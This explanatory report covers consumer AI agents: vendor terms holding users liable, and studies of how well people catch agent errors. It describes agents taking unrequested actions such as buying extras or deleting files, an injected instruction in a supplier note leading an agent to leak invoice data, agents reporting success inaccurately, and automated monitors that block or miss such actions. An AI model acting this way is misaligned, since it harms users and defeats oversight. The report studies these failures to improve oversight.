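OpenAI's terms require users to set permissions and check results, which other vendors mostly just recommend. OpenAI asks for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". A user could reasonably leave a dot alone while it compares kettles, but should probably read a message to their landlord before the dot sends it.

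This flexible standard suits an agent that does many kinds of work, but users can't be sure in advance that they have done enough. After an expensive mistake, someone could easily argue that the oversight was inadequate simply because the mistake got through. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether users must review actions before or after they happen. If a dot works overnight within the permissions it already has, most people could only review its work the next morning.

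OpenAI directs users with a payment error to their bank or payment provider. That can work for a wrong charge, and purchases through ChatGPT Wallet keep the card's dispute protections. But a bank can't help when a dot sends a confidential email to the wrong client.

For connected apps, OpenAI goes further and describes the actions as the user's own. It holds users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps" and gives requesting a restaurant reservation as one example. Under this wording, if ChatGPT books the wrong evening through an app, the booking counts as the user's action.

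### Anthropic's terms for actions

Anthropic's consumer terms cover both agents and ordinary chat. They define "Actions" as things Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data, and make the user responsible for all of them. Users also agree that Actions may contain errors or not work as they intended, and that they shouldn't rely on an Action without independently confirming its accuracy.

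The confirmation rule is easier to apply to a chatbot's answer than to an agent's action. A user can look up a date in Claude's answer, but to check an action they have to open the account it affected. To confirm that Claude has unsubscribed them from 40 newsletters, they would need to check their mailbox or the senders' websites. That may be worthwhile for important tasks, but doing it every time would use up much of the time the agent saved.

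These terms took effect in October 2025, before Anthropic made Auto the default in its Chrome side panel. They don't distinguish between permission modes, so a user is just as responsible for a message that Anthropic's classifier approved as for one they read and approved themselves.

### Tasks that users may not delegate

Both companies also forbid users to rely on their products for certain tasks. OpenAI doesn't allow users to use output about a person for decisions that could have a legal or material effect on that person, including decisions about housing, credit or employment. A landlord who asked the cloud browser to read rental applications and reject the weakest would probably break this rule, even if the agent didn't refuse.

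Anthropic's terms of service don't allow users to rely on Claude's actions to buy or sell securities. Claude in Chrome is also prohibited from trading, so it should refuse. If it trades anyway, the user may have broken the terms as well as lost money.

### How much a user could recover

Suppose an agent books a non-refundable $900 hotel room for the wrong week. The user lives in the United States and has paid $20 a month for the agent for a year. Even if the user could show that the vendor was at fault, the vendor's terms would limit how much the user could recover.

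OpenAI limits its total liability to the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more. In this case the limit would be $240, so the user would lose at least $660. Anthropic counts only six months of fees, so its limit would be $120 and the user would lose at least $780. For someone in their first month, the limit would be $100 with either company.

To recover any money up to these limits, users would first have to establish that the company was liable, despite having agreed to be responsible for the agent's actions. Both companies also provide their services "as is", without promising that they will work correctly. Fowler's loss of $31.43 is below both limits, so his difficulty would have been proving liability.

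Anthropic's general terms are stricter than OpenAI's. OpenAI excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits, but users could still claim direct losses up to its liability limit. Anthropic also excludes direct losses, as far as the law allows, so its $120 limit would matter only if that exclusion failed.

Anthropic also requires users to indemnify it, which means covering its losses and legal fees when a claim arises from their use of Claude or from Claude's actions. If Claude sent a client's confidential contract to a competitor and the client sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the user to pay its legal fees. Anthropic limits what it owes users but not what they may owe it. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

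### How the terms differ in Europe

European consumers generally have better terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, set no fixed limit on how much a consumer can recover. OpenAI promises to use reasonable skill and care, and accepts responsibility for losses that it caused by breaking the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them.

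This could help someone whose dot buys the wrong thing, because OpenAI has known since Operator that agents make such mistakes. But the service terms apply in Europe too, so the user is still responsible for overseeing the dot and for its transactions. A court would have to reconcile the two sets of promises.

In Europe, Anthropic still caps its liability but drops the requirement that users indemnify it. The cap is at least €100 in the version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the EEA and Switzerland, and at least £100 in the British version (2025). In the British version, Anthropic accepts responsibility, up to the cap, for foreseeable losses caused by its negligence or breach of contract. Both versions preserve users' statutory rights, and the caps don't apply where the law forbids them. Users remain responsible for all of Claude's actions.

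| Contract | Cap on what the company owes (whichever is greater) | Must the user indemnify the company? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | 12 months' fees or $100 | Only businesses and organisations |
| OpenAI, Europe, private use | No fixed cap | No |
| OpenAI, Europe, business use | 12 months' fees or $100 | Only businesses and organisations |
| Anthropic, general terms | Six months' fees or $100 | Yes |
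| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | Six months' fees or €100 | No |
| Anthropic, United Kingdom | Six months' fees or £100 | No |

A user's location also affects how they can pursue a claim. Outside Europe, OpenAI requires arbitration, in which a private individual decides the dispute instead of a judge. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, and they can still bring an individual case in small claims court, which is probably the most practical option for a dispute over a $900 hotel room. Anthropic's general terms require lawsuits to be filed in San Francisco, even by a user in Ohio. European consumers can use their local courts.

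OpenAI also bars class actions outside Europe. If an agent made the same $30 error for 10,000 people, they would lose $300,000 in total, but hardly any of them would have a good reason to pursue a $30 claim alone.

### Using a consumer plan for work

According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, the terms that apply to Claude Cowork depend on the user's plan. The consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, while separate commercial terms cover Team and Enterprise.

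In the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Anthropic's consumer terms forbid any commercial or business use. A self-employed translator in Lyon who has Cowork prepare her invoices on a Pro plan would break these terms, although this is an obvious use for an agent that works with files and email. The terms also exclude liability for lost profit or business, so she would have little protection if Cowork sent a client the wrong price.

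OpenAI's European terms permit business use, but the cap and indemnity then apply. The translator could therefore have a consumer's protection when the agent orders her groceries, but come under the business rules when it emails an invoice later that afternoon.

OpenAI indemnifies its Enterprise customers, but not consumers, against claims that ChatGPT's output infringes someone's intellectual property. This could matter to a company that publishes text written by an agent, but it doesn't cover an agent's mistake, such as ordering the wrong part. A customer can lose the protection by disabling or ignoring a relevant safety feature, and the indemnity doesn't cover beta features.

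### Other websites' terms

Anthropic expects users of Claude in Chrome to respect the terms of the websites it visits, including any restrictions on automated access. OpenAI warns users of dots that other companies' terms may apply to their purchases. It also tells them, in capital letters, not to enable a connected app unless they have reviewed the app's terms and privacy policy.

Few people will read each website's terms to check whether they allow agents. Someone who asks an agent to compare fares on eight airline websites would have to read eight sets of terms before starting. In auto browse, Gemini chooses the websites, so the user may not know which terms to read. The vendors are in a better position to check, because they could keep a list of websites that refuse agents and have the software stop when it reaches one.

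Amazon did object to Perplexity's agent, Comet, and later sued. In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) argued that agents making purchases for customers must operate transparently, so that a company can monitor them and restrict conduct that harms the shopping experience or puts customers' data at risk. *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* reports that Amazon had already warned Perplexity several times that Comet was breaking its terms by not identifying itself as an agent. Perplexity called the letter a threat to all internet users and replied that an agent acting at a person's direction has the "same permissions" as that person.

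Perplexity's argument is strongest when the agent does something the customer could do by hand, such as reordering printer ink. Amazon already allows the customer to use the account, and the order would be the same either way. But this doesn't address Amazon's complaint about identification, because permission to shop may not include permission to send software that a shop can't distinguish from a person.

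Identifying its agent would disadvantage Perplexity, because a website that can recognise agents can also block them. Amazon may have a commercial reason to block them, since an agent looking for the cheapest ink is unlikely to respond to advertisements. The technology blog Educated Guesswork treats the case as part of a wider tension between users and websites over who decides how people use a site. It explains that an agentic browser communicates with websites through the same kind of browser engine as an ordinary one. Websites may therefore struggle to recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself.

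Constantin reports that by November 2026 United Airlines had said it would block agents from booking tickets, Amazon had stopped them from buying on its platform, and Schwab and JPMorgan were blocking them too. A United customer can still ask an agent to plan a trip but must book the flight themselves, whatever permission they have given the agent.

At a bank or brokerage, a block can also protect the customer. If the brokerage recognises the agent, the block could prevent a mistaken trade even when the agent's own rules against trading fail.

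OpenAI has warned that some websites may also block agents unintentionally, and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. A user could approve an order for concert tickets and find days later that the seller has cancelled it. OpenAI has published guidance for businesses that want to let its agents through, but until more of them follow it, a user's approval won't guarantee that a purchase goes ahead.

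### Whether users have enough control to be responsible

Critics object that companies make users responsible for something they can't adequately control. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined OpenAI's claim, at the launch of ChatGPT agent, that "you're always in control". The organisation pointed out that OpenAI left users to weigh the risks when deciding what information to give the agent. It also asked what would happen to data belonging to a user's family or employer. For example, a sister whose medical news is in the user's inbox hasn't agreed to the agent's access and has no settings to limit it.

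Users also don't control how the model interprets a page or whether it recognises a click as a purchase. The vendor chooses the defaults and the prohibited actions, and can change both, as Anthropic did when it began to allow permanent deletion. A user who missed that change would still be responsible for a mistaken deletion.

The main defense of these terms is that the user chooses the task, the accounts and the mode. OpenAI's terms for dots begin by telling users that they decide what access, authority and instructions to give. The vendor can't know which of two clients named Smith the user meant. If vendors had to pay for every such mistake, they would probably raise prices and ask for many more confirmations, which would affect careful users too.

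This reply is convincing when the user's own choice led to the loss. Someone who selects Skip in Claude, against Anthropic's advice, has accepted a risk they could easily have avoided. Robb's case is harder, because he allowed Muse to answer Marketplace messages but didn't expect it to arrange a visit. The reply is weakest in cases like Fowler's. He chose the task and logged in to the shop, but he hadn't turned off any safeguard, and OpenAI acknowledged that its own had failed. The companies' terms treat all these situations in much the same way.

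Loyal Agents, a project that compared AI companies' consumer terms in April 2026, found that xAI, the maker of Grok, also held users responsible, said they used the service at their sole risk, and capped its own liability. Vendors could accept responsibility for some failures without accepting it for all. Loyal Agents noted that a company building an agent on another company's model can accept limited duties in its own customer agreement, even if the model's maker accepts none.

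One such duty might be to refund any purchase the agent made without a confirmation the company had promised. The company should be able to check its logs for the confirmation request, so these claims would be easier to settle than disputes over what the user meant. If this happened in one purchase in 10,000 and the average loss was $50, refunds would cost half a cent per purchase. The real figures could be much higher, but the companies are better placed than their customers to find out.

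## Whether users can carry out these duties

Under the vendors' terms, users are responsible for an agent's mistakes, whether or not they had a fair chance to catch them. Several studies since September 2025 have measured how many mistakes people catch. Most of the studies are small, and much of the evidence comes from programmers, whose work differs from booking a hotel or clearing an inbox.

### Checking a finished task

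Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran their three studies on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that operates a browser, runs code and handles files. Its users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve actions that are hard to reverse. They can also read a trace, a record of the agent's steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got these results:

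| Task | Attempts | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the screen at the right time.

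In the one wrong pizza order, the trace listed three items but the cart held two. The participant read the trace and believed it. The Verge's reporter found a similar error with ChatGPT agent only by opening the Etsy cart.

In the second study, the researchers tested three ways of summarising a finished task with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it to be wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's method looked sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

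The third study put the checklist into a new display and compared it with the standard trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four per display, and half were wrong. The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, then corrects slightly for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

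For example, people who correctly found an error took 271 seconds on average with the standard trace and 230 with the new display. Individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference gives a g of about −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. A negative g means the new display was faster.

| Measure | Standard trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
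|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are very wide because there were so few participants. The first two include zero, so the display may have had no effect on speed or accuracy, and the third barely excludes zero. The time saving was also smaller across all answers, including the correct ones (g = −0.29).

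The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display also seems to have made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

These participants knew their job was to judge the answers. They had about five minutes for each and could open a browser and do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so ordinary users may well miss more.

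### Watching the agent work

Someone who watches an agent can step in before a mistake does any harm. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do so, using web pages designed to manipulate users. Each of 22 participants did eight short tasks alone and oversaw eight others by watching recordings of Operator. In this minimal version of watch mode, participants could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest to show disagreement.

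Every mock website contained one of 16 dark patterns, designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. These are some of the results:

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided while overseeing Operator |
|---|---:|---:|
| An extra item in the cart | 70% | 100% |
| A box already ticked to share data | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded checkbox | 46% | 82% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
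| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues' results table shows improvements with oversight in ten of the 16 tasks, ties in four and declines in two, although they write that oversight helped in 14. Each percentage is based on about eleven people, so one person's choice changes it by roughly nine percentage points.

Some of the improvement probably came from the agent. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the dark patterns and stopped to ask about the other five. So in most of the tasks, a supervisor could do well just by letting the recording play. The user's judgement mattered more in the five where Operator asked, where results ranged from 82% for the confusingly worded checkbox to 25% for the registration.

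Participants mostly protected themselves by stopping when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Anthropic similarly advises users to stop Claude if it opens an unexpected site or turns to an unrelated topic. This rule works even if the user can't say what is wrong with the page. But participants lost nothing by skipping a recording, and people may hesitate to stop a real agent that has spent half an hour on a task.

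People also noticed less when they oversaw the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. After Operator picked a product, one participant "did not even see other ones". Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its browser, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

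So people who watch an agent may catch its odd steps but stop looking for a better option. That would be a problem with the electricity plans, where the expensive mistake is choosing a plan that looks ordinary. The recordings were also short, so the study can't show how well people watch after an hour, when they would presumably be more tired.

### Errors that look like success

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed twelve regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Some did so deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only later that they hadn't checked properly. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it", and another said they might not notice the lapse at all when busy.

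The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which the supplied checks didn't catch. In the remaining two it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and was explained in a comment.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

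In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required check, but often the extra checking couldn't have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose this. Participants had to test a charge with a refund or read the code closely enough to find the fault.

A user who opens a hotel confirmation on a website may check only that the booking exists, not that it is for the right week. An error message would make them look again, but a successful booking for the wrong week looks much like one for the right week.

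Seeing an agent fail may make users more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

How often people fix errors also depends on the error. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in another task. Their overall rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second half of the experiment, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Agents rarely give users such feedback.

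### Approving a single action

Confirming an action demands less of users than checking a whole task, because they have only one action to judge. Participants in the study of dark patterns almost always examined the agent's work when the agent explicitly asked, for example before it placed an order. But examining a request doesn't help much if the request doesn't mention the problem.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the request doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

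The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers answer twelve requests each, half of which went against the user's instructions. Different groups saw different amounts of information:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
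| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. The benefit of organising it better is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. Real attacks are much rarer, so real users have less reason to be suspicious. People also took about twice as long to read the better displays as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 20 requests would take 11 minutes, which is more than many users will spend on a task they have delegated.

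Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people closer to the typical user of a browser agent. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

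One group of 34 people had to approve every action. They allowed 40% of the unrequested ones:

| Unrequested action | Approved |
|---|---:|
| Calling the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Adding $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently deleting an old timesheet | 35% |
| Reading recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Reading private messages | 35% |
| Buying a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Posting publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

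Some of these approvals may have been sensible. A traveller might welcome the agent's call to the airport, and excluding that item lowers the approval rate to 32%. Participants also weren't spending their own money. Still, about a third agreed to buy insurance or a lounge pass that nobody had requested, even though they could see the price. They may have treated the approval request as a helpful suggestion instead of checking whether it belonged to the task.

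Another group of 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They saw about 11 approval requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were shown. Overall, this group blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action individually.

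Yan describes a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. It is less clear why these participants approved so many of the agent's requests. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Assignment to the groups also wasn't fully random, since Yan added later recruits only to the group with rules. But the result is a warning about permission settings in general, because people in all the groups reported feeling similarly in control.

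### How experienced developers manage

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly. These people understood the risks better than most, yet they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into the stages before and after:

- They wrote standing instructions and listed actions the agent must never take.
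- They agreed a plan with the agent and questioned the parts that looked wrong.
- They split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately.
- They reviewed the finished code, most strictly when other systems depended on it.

The study didn't measure whether these habits reduced errors, and twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. But the habits fit the experimental results fairly well, since a small task has fewer steps where an error could go unnoticed.

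Some of the ways developers supervise coding agents carry over to browsing. A user can block the agent from their bank's website, correct a plan before the agent starts, and ask for a comparison of electricity plans before telling it to switch. Reviewing the result is harder. A developer can see which lines an agent changed, test them repeatedly and restore the old version. A user cannot repeat the purchase of a non-refundable flight to test it or get the money back, and few websites show everything that an agent changed in an account.

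Developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, some trusted the agent. Doing the same could cost consumers money, since someone may ask an agent to compare insurance policies precisely because they don't understand insurance.

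### Habit or good judgement?

Experiments show what people do over an hour or so, but the best figures for longer use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The second source also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

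Anthropic also compared new and experienced users in a February 2026 report. According to a summary in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, the use of automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

These figures could mean that people stop reading. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned supports this view. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

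In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, one developer admitted to approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do to the files. Such reports can't show how often automatic approval goes well, because people rarely report cases where nothing went wrong.

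The other interpretation is that users have moved sensibly from approving each step to watching for trouble. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person would also approve 97%. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't agree to everything. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual, as an attentive supervisor would.

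However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who has turned off permission requests can no longer refuse an action when the agent asks, so they have to interrupt instead. According to Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asks about every action by default, so part of the increase in automatic approval may reflect people changing a setting to suit them. Experienced users may also differ from those who tried the agent and gave up.

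The two interpretations probably explain different cases. Habit explains the testers' results better, because a clearly dangerous command should stand out even after 50 safe ones. Watching for trouble makes sense when the trouble is visible, such as an agent opening the wrong site. It does little when a defect has no visible signs or the user has left to make dinner.

All these figures call for some caution, because Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check and the testers weren't protecting their own files. A shopper who sees three requests in an evening may also read them more carefully than a programmer who sees three hundred. Still, the decline within a single session is a good reason for vendors not to ask about trivial steps.

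### Which duties suit people best

The studies suggest that people do best when they already know the right answer and can compare it with something on the screen.

| Duty | How well it suits users | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entering one's own password | Well | The login page may be fake |
| Approving a purchase with a clear total | Fairly well | The user may accept an extra they never requested |
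| Stopping an agent after an obvious wrong turn | Fairly well, if the user is watching | The user may be away or slow to react |
| Setting permissions beforehand | Unevenly | People often postpone the decision by choosing "ask" |
| Approving an action whose risk comes from earlier steps | Poorly, if the request is short | The request may hide the reason for refusing |
| Finding a quiet error in a long task | Poorly | The result may look finished and correct |

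None of these studies tested password entry directly. It seems manageable because users supply something they know, the agent can't continue without it, and they don't have to assess what the agent has done so far. They still have to recognise the website, so OpenAI's automated phishing check is a sensible addition.

A clear total works similarly because the user can compare it with the price they expected. Even without an agent, 70% of participants in the study of dark patterns noticed the extra item in their cart and corrected it. The results for travel insurance and lounge passes suggest that a request should also show whether the user asked for the item, since people may judge a price acceptable without remembering that they never wanted the item.

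Finding an error that the agent didn't flag in a long task is the hardest duty, because the user must look for it among many correct steps, often after doing something else. If an agent sorts 400 emails and archives one unpaid bill, the agent may report only that the inbox is tidy. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, notes that people must either rely on the agent's report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect its steps themselves.

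Users can make this duty easier by checking the agent's work against a source the agent didn't write, such as the shop's order page for a purchase or a list of bills still due for the emails. This takes time, so it is best kept for tasks where a mistake would be serious. It also works only if the user knows what to compare, which was the difficulty in the programming experiment.

### The case for automated review

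The strongest argument for letting software approve actions is that people did much worse in the same test. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone. The check also worked equally well in long and short sessions.

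Hossain and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, found a similar advantage with a different system. They built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from and compares each action with the user's instructions. In scripted tests, it detected 107 of 120 violations. When it could block actions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate runs, 100 of 120 instead of 104. However, the monitor needed a full record of the agent's actions, which a browser agent's vendor may not have for every website.

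Automated checks do worse when the danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic also tested its check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user intended. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

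The same mistake could happen in a browser. If a user asks an agent to "cancel the subscriptions I don't need", an automated check can confirm that cancelling a music service fits the request, but it has no way to detect that the user's daughter listens to it every day. The user could answer that immediately, so this is a good decision to return to them.

Referring an action to the user doesn't guarantee a good decision. Yan's study included a third group, of 44 people, for whom an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user. The model referred all seven of the unrequested actions, so it made no dangerous mistakes. The participants then approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the people who had to answer all 18 requests.

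Fewer interruptions apparently didn't make this group more careful, at least over a session of about eleven minutes. The requests described each action in the same neutral words that the other groups saw. Vendors might get better answers by repeating the user's original instruction beside the action, as in the more successful displays that Hossain and colleagues tested. A user who sees "book a ride to the airport" next to "buy a $25 lounge pass" is more likely to notice that the pass wasn't part of the task.
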